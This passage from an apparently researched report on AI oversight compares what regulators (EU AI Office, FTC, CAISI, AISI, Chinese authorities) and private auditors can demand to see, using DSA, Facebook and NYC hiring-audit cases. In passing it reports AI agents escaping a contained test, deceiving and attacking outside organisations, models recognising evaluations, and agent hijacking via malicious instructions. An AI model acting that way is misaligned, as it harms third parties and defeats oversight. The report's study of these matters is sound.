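The laboratory may test a sample instead of every chip. Sampling is sensible for checking a chip model's design, but less reliable for catching a few stronger chips hidden in a shipment. If an exporter hid 20 stronger chips in a shipment of 1,000, a laboratory that tested 50 at random would miss all 20 about 35% of the time.

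After export, the chips' use matters more than their speed, but a laboratory in the United States can't observe how they are used. The exporter has to confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe how the buyer screens its customers, and list certain remote users. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must also verify that the buyer won't pass on weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. Much of this information comes from the buyer. The bureau says it will routinely check relevant parts by any method it considers appropriate, but the rule doesn't require an independent auditor to visit the data centre in China. A laboratory certificate is therefore good evidence of what the exporter shipped, but it reveals almost nothing about which models the buyer trains on the chips.

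### Does the global firm see more than the national regulator?

A global accounting network could probably see more of the German bank's system than any one regulator could, provided that Company A and its suppliers cooperate. The network has people near every site, and they can begin as soon as the contracts allow. A regulator has to arrange access one country at a time. In late 2025, for example, the PCAOB entered into cooperative arrangements with the audit regulators of Lithuania and Cyprus. BaFin would need Singapore's help to inspect a server there if the company refused.

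The network's advantage disappears if a supplier refuses access. The Indian contractor can turn away the Indian member firm, which has no power to compel it, and the German firm can only report the gap. The Wirecard case also shows that a network can have offices close to the evidence and still not collect it.

A network could learn even more by pooling what its members see. Ten of its national firms might be auditing or advising banks that use the same model. One leak of customer records could look like a local mistake, but the same leak in ten countries would point to the model or its hosting. But each firm has to keep its clients' information confidential, and because some of the banks compete, sharing details of their systems may also raise problems under competition law. Because the firms are legally separate, a member that passes on a warning also takes a risk it could avoid by staying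 silent. It may be sued if the warning is wrong, while the benefit goes to another firm's client.

Clients could solve part of this problem by agreeing in their contracts to let member firms share a short list of facts, such as hashes, filter versions and the number of serious failures. For findings too sensitive to publish, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. German law already requires a bank's financial auditor to tell BaFin about certain serious problems it finds. A similar duty for AI audits would at least get the German firm's findings to one regulator, though BaFin might still need permission to pass them to Singapore.

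No accounting network appears to have published an audit that follows one AI system through several countries, so there is no record of how often these barriers would stop such an audit or what the auditors would miss. METR's deepest investigations were inside American companies and didn't involve a chain of foreign auditors. A bank could start to fill this gap with a small trial. It could ask its auditor to collect hashes from every hosting site on the same day and publish how many sites responded, how long each took, and which law or contract led to each refusal.

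## What can public regulators demand to see, and what have they obtained?

A company that refuses to give a regulator evidence may be fined, whereas an auditor that is refused can only report the gap in its evidence. But the regulator still has to demand the evidence and have staff who can examine it. The European Commission has the strongest powers over frontier developers outside China, but so far it has mostly sent them questions. British and American testing institutes have tested many models without such powers.

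### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, and its formal powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity.

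Under Article 91, the AI Office can require documents and information, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data. To check Company A's claim that it safety-tests every model before release, the office could ask for a list of its releases, with the date and results of each test. Company A would risk a fine for leaving a model off the list, but normally not for misleading a private auditor.

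The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A request for access must state its purpose, its deadline and the possible fines.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.

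The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Article 101 of the Act applies the same maximum to refusing information or access, not the 1% that Christoph gives.

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific about what this can include. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

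| What the Commission can request | How its testers could use it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Record a hash, then check later whether customers still get the same version |
| Source code | Read how the filters and routing work |
| Hosting infrastructure | Find out which model and filters are answering requests |
| Permission to inspect and change the system's state as it runs | Suppress signs of evaluation awareness and see whether behaviour gets worse |
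| Any level of access that employees have | Use internal versions without the public product's safeguards |

The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the access it gets, which would rule out tight limits on requests.

The regulator can require the developer to switch off any logging that could record its tests, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This would help give it the unobserved test environment that Brundage and colleagues want for auditors. But the same logs help a company detect theft, so a developer could reasonably object to turning them off while outsiders can access its weights. Switching them off also wouldn't stop the model from recognising a test.

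These powers would give the Commission deeper technical access than METR has described in any of its published reviews. But Articles 91 to 93 don't let officials search a company's offices or compel its engineers to give interviews, so officials may miss differences between what the company documents and what it does. The AI Office has set up a confidential whistleblower tool that could help it learn about such differences if someone comes forward.

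### Forty people and sixty advisers

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández, June 2026). Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds.

METR's eleven-week project at Anthropic gives a rough idea of what 40 people could do. Answering its one question took about 27.5 person-weeks. If ten members of the safety unit did nothing else for 44 weeks a year, they could answer about 16 questions of that size. This would be useful, but it wouldn't cover every important claim by every frontier developer. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030.

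The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, including directly from its 60-member Scientific Panel. The members it lists include Miles Brundage, Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and most work in academia.

When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible and doesn't automatically exclude experts with such contracts, but it could make some of the most experienced evaluators harder to appoint, because they gained their experience through agreements with developers.

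### Questions first

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office called the requests "simple" but asked additional questions of developers whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he has seen the process from the companies' side.

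The EU sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies, while some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security. Those questions included how the developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations.

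The answers could let the Commission compare private evaluations across companies, which no customer can do now. But the Commission has to protect business secrets in the documents it obtains for formal proceedings. Even the company under investigation normally sees other parties' confidential documents only through outside lawyers and experts. A bank that buys a model may therefore never learn what the Commission saw.

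OpenAI and Anthropic also received questions about their agents' attacks on outside organisations during tests in summer 2026. Both had already volunteered material, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

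The implementing regulation lets the Commission use its investigative powers to get deeper access before it opens formal proceedings. At that stage it can even order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. Opening proceedings would mainly start the process that can lead to a fine, in which a company has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings.

Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission has not announced any compulsory model evaluations. It has obtained written answers and documents, but there is no public sign that it has obtained weights or access to a developer's servers. This pace is slow compared with how quickly models change, though not unusual for the Commission. Christoph points out that its early cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, led to no fines in the first year.

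The office has also said that it prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). These may get an answer sooner than a legal demand would. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

### Does the law cover a model in the laboratory?

The OpenAI case also raises the question of whether the Commission can demand evidence about a model that nobody outside the company can use. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exception applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

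OpenAI could argue that it was running a laboratory test and never meant to test anything in the real world. The Commission could reply that the agents attacked a real company, so the test was no longer confined to the laboratory. Stanciuc reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

A developer may also use an unreleased model for everyday work, such as writing code for its products. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use and tests them against the research exceptions. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, says that the obligations for models should not apply when a model is used purely for internal processes that don't affect people's rights and are not essential to providing a product or service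 to others. A model that writes most of the code for a public chatbot could well be essential to that product, which is much less likely for a model used only in hacking tests.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that companies keep in-house, such as the research model behind most of the agents in the OpenAI incident.

The Commission probably has a stronger claim to evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released, but a case limited to that model would leave out most of what happened. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the incident. Herbosch, a member of the Commission's Scientific Panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that this report was mandatory but that reports of future incidents may not be.

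METR's investigators therefore read transcripts from a model that the Commission may have no legal right to examine. They had access only because OpenAI invited them.

### The postponed rules for high-risk uses

The Commission's powers over models provide little information about how a bank or an employer uses one. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, including many that companies use to choose job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan. Among other things, deployers will have to assign people to oversee these systems and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

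The EU has postponed these rules until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Until then, authorities can't use them to demand that a German bank hand over the logs of its AI credit checks. If the bank deletes those logs in the meantime, an inspector in 2028 won't be able to recover them.

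The bank's customer-service chatbot would probably not count as high-risk anyway. The supplier must already make sure the chatbot tells people they are talking to an AI. National authorities enforce this rule for most systems, but the AI Office enforces it when one company provides both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

Other laws partly fill the gap. Banking supervisors can examine a bank's technology, and data protection authorities can investigate how it uses personal data. But these authorities look for particular problems, so they may not check whether the model behind a chatbot is the one its developer tested for safety.

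The developer rules also have a transitional period. Wilson Sonsini notes that developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### American tests and subpoenas

Voluntary testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began under its predecessor, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. The predecessor and its British counterpart then tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

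Voluntary tests can still uncover serious faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could combine these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent to take control of the systems the agent could access in that session. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

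CAISI can test some foreign models without anyone's agreement, because their developers publish the weights. In September 2025 it reported on DeepSeek's models, which it had downloaded and run on its own servers. On average, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. But CAISI couldn't learn from the weights what data DeepSeek had trained on or how the company protects users of its own app.

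The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents, written answers and testimony when it suspects an unfair or deceptive practice. If a company advertises that it tests every model before release, for example, the FTC can ask for the test records and question the people who signed them. The company can challenge a demand, and the FTC has to go to court to enforce it. The FTC's job is to protect consumers, which doesn't include certifying AI as safe.

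In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

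The FTC can take sworn testimony, a power that Articles 91 to 93 don't give the AI Office. Testimony could reveal pressure or disagreement that a file would leave out. But the FTC generally keeps evidence from its investigations confidential, and outsiders don't know what it has obtained. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a long list of questions, including some about training data, and it appears to have published no findings from that investigation.

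### What companies file in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

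California also requires companies to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. The EU may not be able to demand this. The summaries are confidential. They would omit any risk the company had overlooked, and the office doesn't get to test the models.

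Companies generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it may not have qualified, unless the agents' deception brought it under another part of the definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the attack shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

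New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, has similar requirements but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York has not yet received any filings under it.

Neither law requires an independent audit. A draft of SB 53 would have required one every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. For now, an outside auditor could check whether each company follows its own published plan.

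### British tests without a British law

Britain's AISI relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, but it says it had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. OpenAI gave it non-public details of ChatGPT Agent's safeguards, versions of the models without some of their protections, and the written reasoning of a system that monitors the agent for misuse. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

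This is more technical evidence than the Commission is known to have obtained using its legal powers. Developers have good reasons to cooperate with AISI, which finds flaws they can fix before criminals exploit them and has access to government security expertise. They may be less willing to help an authority that could use the same evidence to fine them.

But AISI can't demand more time or access to a model that a company would rather keep private. A developer that expected a bad result could refuse the next test without breaking any law, and the public might not find out.

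### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and a filing before releasing generative AI services to the public if those services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had listed 302 services that had completed the process.

The authorities can also inspect a service. The company must then explain the source, size and types of its training data, how people labelled the data, and how its algorithms work, and give the inspectors any technical help they need. This is a more direct legal route to information about training data than any described in the EU's implementing regulation.

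For the assessments, a 2024 technical standard required the company, or an outside assessor it hired, to manually check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which at least 96% had to be acceptable. The standard also required testing at least 1,000 of the model's answers, with at least 90% acceptable. A national standard has since replaced it.

A model could therefore pass even if nearly one answer in ten was unacceptable. The test would probably also miss a danger that appeared once in 10,000 answers. Much of the standard covers political content, discrimination and other unlawful material, so a pass provides little evidence about whether people could lose control of a model.

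China's 2023 rules also have a research exemption, which covers companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A powerful model that only the company's own engineers use could therefore fall outside the filing system, although other Chinese laws may give the authorities access to it.

### Who can see what

The table compares what private firms and public authorities can see. "Seen" means at least one body of that kind has examined such evidence at an AI developer, unless otherwise noted in the cell. "Obtainable" means the body could get the evidence under a law or with the company's consent, but no published case shows that it has. "Out of reach" means the evidence falls outside both the body's legal powers and its normal work. The first row excludes models whose weights anyone can download.

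| Evidence | Evaluator | Accounting firm | Consultancy | EU Commission | US federal bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Obtainable by consent | Obtainable by consent | Out of reach | Obtainable by law | Obtainable by consent |
| Unreleased models | Seen | Obtainable by consent | Obtainable by consent | Obtainable by law, but disputed | Seen, before release |
| Training data | Obtainable by consent | Obtainable by consent | Out of reach | Obtainable by law | Obtainable by law |
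| Compute records | Seen | Seen, for spending only | Out of reach | Obtainable by law | Obtainable by law |
| Live configurations | Seen, for internal monitoring only | Seen, at companies that use AI | Seen, at clients | Obtainable by law | Obtainable by law |
| Customers' uses | Obtainable by consent | Obtainable by consent | Seen, at clients | Obtainable by law, mainly from developers | Obtainable by law |
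| Entry to foreign sites | Obtainable by consent | Obtainable by consent | Obtainable by consent | Out of reach | Out of reach |

The Commission has no "seen" cells because requesting information is the only confirmed use of its powers. The replies may well include compute records or details of live settings, in which case some cells are already out of date. The implementing regulation doesn't list datasets among the things the Commission can request, but it could still ask for information about training data under Article 91, or for the same access as the company's own data engineers.

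Consultancies have seen live settings and customers' uses because they install systems for clients. Accenture's work at Anthropic could give it access to unreleased models, but most consultancies have no such arrangement. Accounting firms have seen live settings through AIUC-1 audits of particular agents, but those audits don't cover what a frontier developer runs internally.

US regulators have less legal power to obtain records than European regulators do. The FTC could demand compute records relevant to a suspected deception, but it has no general right to audit every training run, and the federal reporting rule for the largest runs has lapsed.

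Governments are least able to inspect foreign sites because their officials normally need permission to enter a building in another country. They can order a company to produce records it controls abroad, and the Commission can ask for remote access to the servers that host a model. Remote access might be enough to hash the weights in Singapore, but the Commission would have to trust that it was connected to the servers that customers use.

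## When auditors and regulators examined the same company, did they find the same things?

Auditors and public authorities have both examined large online platforms, Facebook's privacy programme and employers that use hiring software, and they often disagreed. They may have asked different questions, examined different periods, had different evidence or had different incentives to be thorough. Nobody can yet compare an auditor's view of a frontier developer with the Commission's, because the Commission has published no findings under its AI Act powers.

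### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month, about 45 million people. These companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal goods or harm to children. They must also offer users recommendations that aren't based on profiling, and keep a public archive of the ads they show.

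DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains that Article 37 of the DSA requires each company to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess its compliance. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions, whereas technical evaluators such as METR have no comparable right.

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist AI auditor, audited Wikipedia.

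The auditor gives each duty a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion is a poor guide to how well a service complied. In 2025, 19 of 23 services got a negative overall opinion, though only 6% of conclusions on individual duties were negative, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). If a service had an independent 6% chance of failing each of 75 duties, it would get a negative overall opinion about 99% of the time.

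Even the number of negative opinions is uncertain. KPMG's study gives a first-year figure of 84%, or 16 of 19, but Compact's *From regulation to reality*, also by KPMG authors, reports 18 negative opinions.

### How closely did auditors examine recommendation systems?

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It covers only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe deeper tests.

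At YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing a user's options, and concluded that the options influenced the system. The public report doesn't give the size of the effect. At Facebook and Instagram, EY described checking that the options existed and were easy to reach. KPMG said it couldn't determine whether TikTok's options had worked properly all year, because it didn't have evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommendation systems.

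KPMG's answer is arguably the most useful of these, because KPMG said what it couldn't establish. But Solarova and colleagues found that auditors who admitted such limits tended to give less positive conclusions, while others gave positive ones without publishing supporting figures. Readers could easily conclude that a platform is worse when its auditor was only more candid.

Auditors also can't safely rely on a platform's own explanations. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who checked only that TikTok offered explanations would have missed that some were false.

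By 2025, auditors gave no negative conclusions on the duties specific to recommendation systems. A year earlier, between 13% and 25% of their conclusions had been negative, depending on the duty. However, MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission found that Facebook and Instagram broke the DSA through addictive design, including their personalised recommendations.

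These results can both be right, because the auditors checked whether platforms explained their recommendations and offered a choice, while the Commission examined whether the design harmed users. Auditors can also raise design problems. In 2025, one gave a platform a negative conclusion under a different article of the DSA, partly because of its infinite scrolling.

### The same duties, platform by platform

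The table compares auditors' conclusions with the Commission's findings on the same duties. "No conclusion" means that the auditor declined to judge.

| Platform and duty | Auditor's conclusion | Commission's finding |
|---|---|---|
| X: ad archive | Positive (FTI, 2024); no conclusion (BDO, 2025) | Breach, December 2025 |
| X: systemic risks | Negative on two main duties (FTI, 2024); no conclusion on them (BDO, 2025) | Still investigating in December 2025 |
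| AliExpress: systemic risks | No conclusion (KPMG, 2024) | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram: systemic risks | No conclusion (EY, 2024) | Preliminary finding of a breach over scam ads, December 2026 |
| Temu: systemic risks | No published audit by December 2025 | €200 million fine, May 2026 |

Auditors and regulators disagreed most clearly about X's ad archive. The DSA requires platforms to let other software search the archive through a programming interface. FTI's auditors tried this and got an error message saying their account had no access. They also thought the results of the ordinary search tool were too difficult for an average user, but they still concluded that X complied.

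The Commission had encountered the same error in repeated trials and treated the failure as a breach. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) states that the Commission need not accept an audit's outcome "at face-value". X blamed a bug it said it had fixed on 13 July 2024, after most of the year FTI was auditing had passed. The Commission had sent X its preliminary findings the day before the reported fix, more than six weeks before FTI finished.

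The Commission also used evidence from outside X. A researcher had collected ads shown to 151 users in France and looked for them in the archive. Only 58% of a random sample of 250 ads appeared there. X objected that the sample was small and covered one country. That is a fair reason not to apply the 58% to all of Europe, but chance can't explain a gap this large. If an auditor had picked ten of those users' ads at random, the chance of finding all ten in the archive would have been less than 1%.

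Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, points out that researchers without confidential information could in principle have reached the same results as the Commission. The difference in evidence therefore didn't come from the Commission's legal powers. Reaching those results required a record of ads that didn't come from X. An auditor looking for a model that an AI developer had left off its list would likewise use a record that didn't come from the developer.

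The Commission and FTI examined the same duty over overlapping periods, so differences in what they examined explain little of their disagreement. The Commission had better evidence that ads were missing, but FTI knew about the access failure and judged it more leniently. Weak incentives may have made FTI lenient, but this explanation is less convincing because FTI was severe elsewhere in the same audit.

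### When the auditor was stricter

FTI was the only first-year auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risks. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but didn't produce the assessment. Sixteen months after FTI finished, the Commission was still investigating X's handling of systemic risks. The Commission may eventually agree with FTI, but an auditor's conclusion doesn't have to survive a legal challenge the way a fine does.

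FTI also differed from its peers in method. The large accounting firms used ISAE 3000, while X's *Independent Audit* (2024) lists standards from ISACA, a professional body for information systems auditors. FTI's team included a machine-learning specialist. One audit is too little evidence to attribute FTI's tougher conclusions to the standards or the specialist.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the Commission's investigation, and then hired BDO. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on ten duties that the Commission was investigating, including those on which FTI had reached negative conclusions. BDO gave a negative overall opinion because of these gaps. Without them, the opinion would have been positive with comments.

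BDO said it couldn't design adequate tests without knowing why the Commission was investigating. But FTI had reached conclusions despite an open investigation, and an auditor can report what its own evidence shows while acknowledging that the regulator may have more. Albert thinks auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. An industry group that includes BDO, EY, KPMG and Deloitte had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Auditors withheld conclusions partly because they lacked evidence, but probably more because of these incentives.

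The same practice explains the gaps at AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram, whose auditors gave no conclusion on what the Commission later faulted. Chávarri (2026), in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, reports that AliExpress was fined for failing to oversee sales of unsafe or illegal products. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists evidence that includes Meta's replies to formal requests, complaints passed on by three national authorities and publicly available material. An auditor could have used at least the public material.

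The auditors who did judge systemic risks mostly applied an easier test than the Commission. Albert found that they checked whether a platform had documented its assessment and linked each risk to a response, while the Commission also judges the quality of the assessment. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) criticises Temu for relying on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. An assessment based on such information could still pass a procedural check if it were well organised. Temu had published no audit by December 2025, so it is unknown whether its auditor would have objected.

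Auditors have recorded more failures than the Commission on some routine duties. In 2025, 43% of audit reports were negative about how promptly and fully platforms told people their decisions on reported content. By January 2026, the Commission had opened 15 DSA investigations on all subjects and concluded three, one with a fine and two with binding commitments. Auditors must examine every applicable duty each year, while the Commission can choose its cases, so the difference doesn't mean that auditors are tougher in general.

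Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices across the first 19 reports. A fall in the number of negative conclusions could therefore mean better compliance, easier tests or both. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 and the highest share in 2025 under the same auditor, which suggests that one year's results can be a poor guide to the next.

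### PwC and Facebook's privacy programme

In 2011 the FTC charged Facebook with telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. A settlement that became final in August 2012 required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it, first in an initial report and then every two years for 20 years.

Facebook hired PwC, whose first three reports covered August 2012 to February 2017. In the third, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively enough over the previous two years to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

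During those two years, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that the data came from up to 87 million people. The heavily redacted public version of PwC's report doesn't mention the episode.

In July 2019 the FTC charged Facebook with violating the 2012 order. It alleged that Facebook had misled users about how much of their data was available to apps their friends used, had given developers access without screening them, and had sometimes enforced its rules according to how much it benefited financially from a developer. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme, although PwC had assessed the same programme favourably. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations.

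The different time periods explain only part of this gap. A charge about facial recognition concerned a policy from April 2018, more than a year after the period covered by PwC's third report. But apps had been collecting data about users' friends throughout the years PwC examined.

PwC and the FTC asked different questions, which probably explains more of the difference in their findings. PwC tested management's description of the privacy programme against criteria specific to Facebook, while the FTC asked whether the programme was reasonable given the risks. If screening developers wasn't among the listed controls, PwC could find every listed control working while unscreened developers continued to collect data. However, the 2012 order required PwC to explain why the controls suited the company and the sensitivity of its data, so PwC also had to assess their design.

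The FTC's legal powers also gave it stronger means of getting evidence. In 2018 the lawyer Megan Gray criticised assessments under FTC orders for relying too heavily on what management asserted. The 2019 settlement forbids Facebook's assessor to rely primarily on such assertions, and the FTC must approve the assessor. These changes suggest that the FTC was concerned about both the evidence and the assessor's independence, but they don't prove that PwC was lenient with Facebook to keep its business.

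PwC had been stricter than the FTC on one point. The New York Times reported in November 2018 that PwC had found, in its 2013 report, only limited evidence that Facebook checked how phone makers and other partners used the data they received. The FTC had this report, but the finding was missing from the redacted version it released to the public. The FTC brought no new case against Facebook until 2019.

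### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The bias auditor compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

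impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women for interviews. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

Few employers appear to have published an audit report. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students examine the websites of 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because an employer needs an audit only if its tool replaces or substantially assists human decisions, and employers judge this for themselves. The students couldn't tell whether an employer used no such tool, had decided that its tool wasn't covered, or was ignoring the law.

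New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that the city's regulator also struggled to identify violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or published an audit, according to a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

The city also missed potential problems at companies it did review. It examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A company could account for more than one of the 17. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's complaint handling and the accuracy of its reviews.

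Both reviews concerned the same law, but the comptroller counted potential violations, which require less proof than violations the city could penalise. Some websites may also have changed between the two reviews. Neither point seems enough to explain a gap of 17 to 1, and DLA Piper's account suggests the city's checks were poor. The two bodies also had different incentives, because the city would have to follow up any violation it found, while the comptroller's job was to find weaknesses in the city's enforcement.

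The comptroller was auditing the regulator here, and neither body was testing whether the hiring tools discriminated, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the private bias audits were. A bias audit also can't protect anyone if the employer decides it doesn't need one, however accurate the audit would have been.

### How far do these cases apply to frontier AI?

PwC used criteria specific to Facebook, and BDO made X responsible for developing benchmarks where needed. An audit against a developer's own safety policy would share this weakness.

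The DSA audits also suggest that auditors with a legal right to evidence may still examine a company superficially. The tests that auditors described in their public reports on recommendation systems were much simpler than METR's work inside AI companies. A law that gives AI auditors access would also need to specify what they must test.

Outsiders can check a social media platform by collecting the ads that users saw, buying goods from a marketplace or counting complaints. These methods won't work for an unreleased AI model, because nobody outside the company uses it. Some of the dangers that AI evaluators look for have also never happened, so they have no record of past harm to compare with the company's assessment. Without these checks, an auditor and a regulator could agree about a frontier model because both had missed the same problem.

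Audits of hiring tools are an even weaker comparison, because a bias auditor uses a fixed formula, while experts disagree about how to measure whether people could lose control of an AI system. The comparison is still useful because New York's employers decide which of their own tools need an audit, and an AI developer may decide which of its models count as new or powerful enough to test.

These cases can't show how often auditors miss serious problems, because regulators tend to investigate companies where they already suspect trouble. Disagreements between auditors and regulators also attract more attention than agreement does.

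A closer comparison may soon be possible. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the DSA, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). If the timetable is the same as for X, OpenAI's duties will start about four months after designation, and its first audit will probably be due around the end of 2027. The auditor will have to examine how OpenAI assesses the service's systemic risks, though not every aspect of how it trains its models. But if the Commission opens a DSA investigation into those risks first, an auditor that follows the accounting firms' guidance may again give no conclusion. The Commission could make that less likely by telling auditors now whether it accepts this practice.

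## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor, and does it change the findings?

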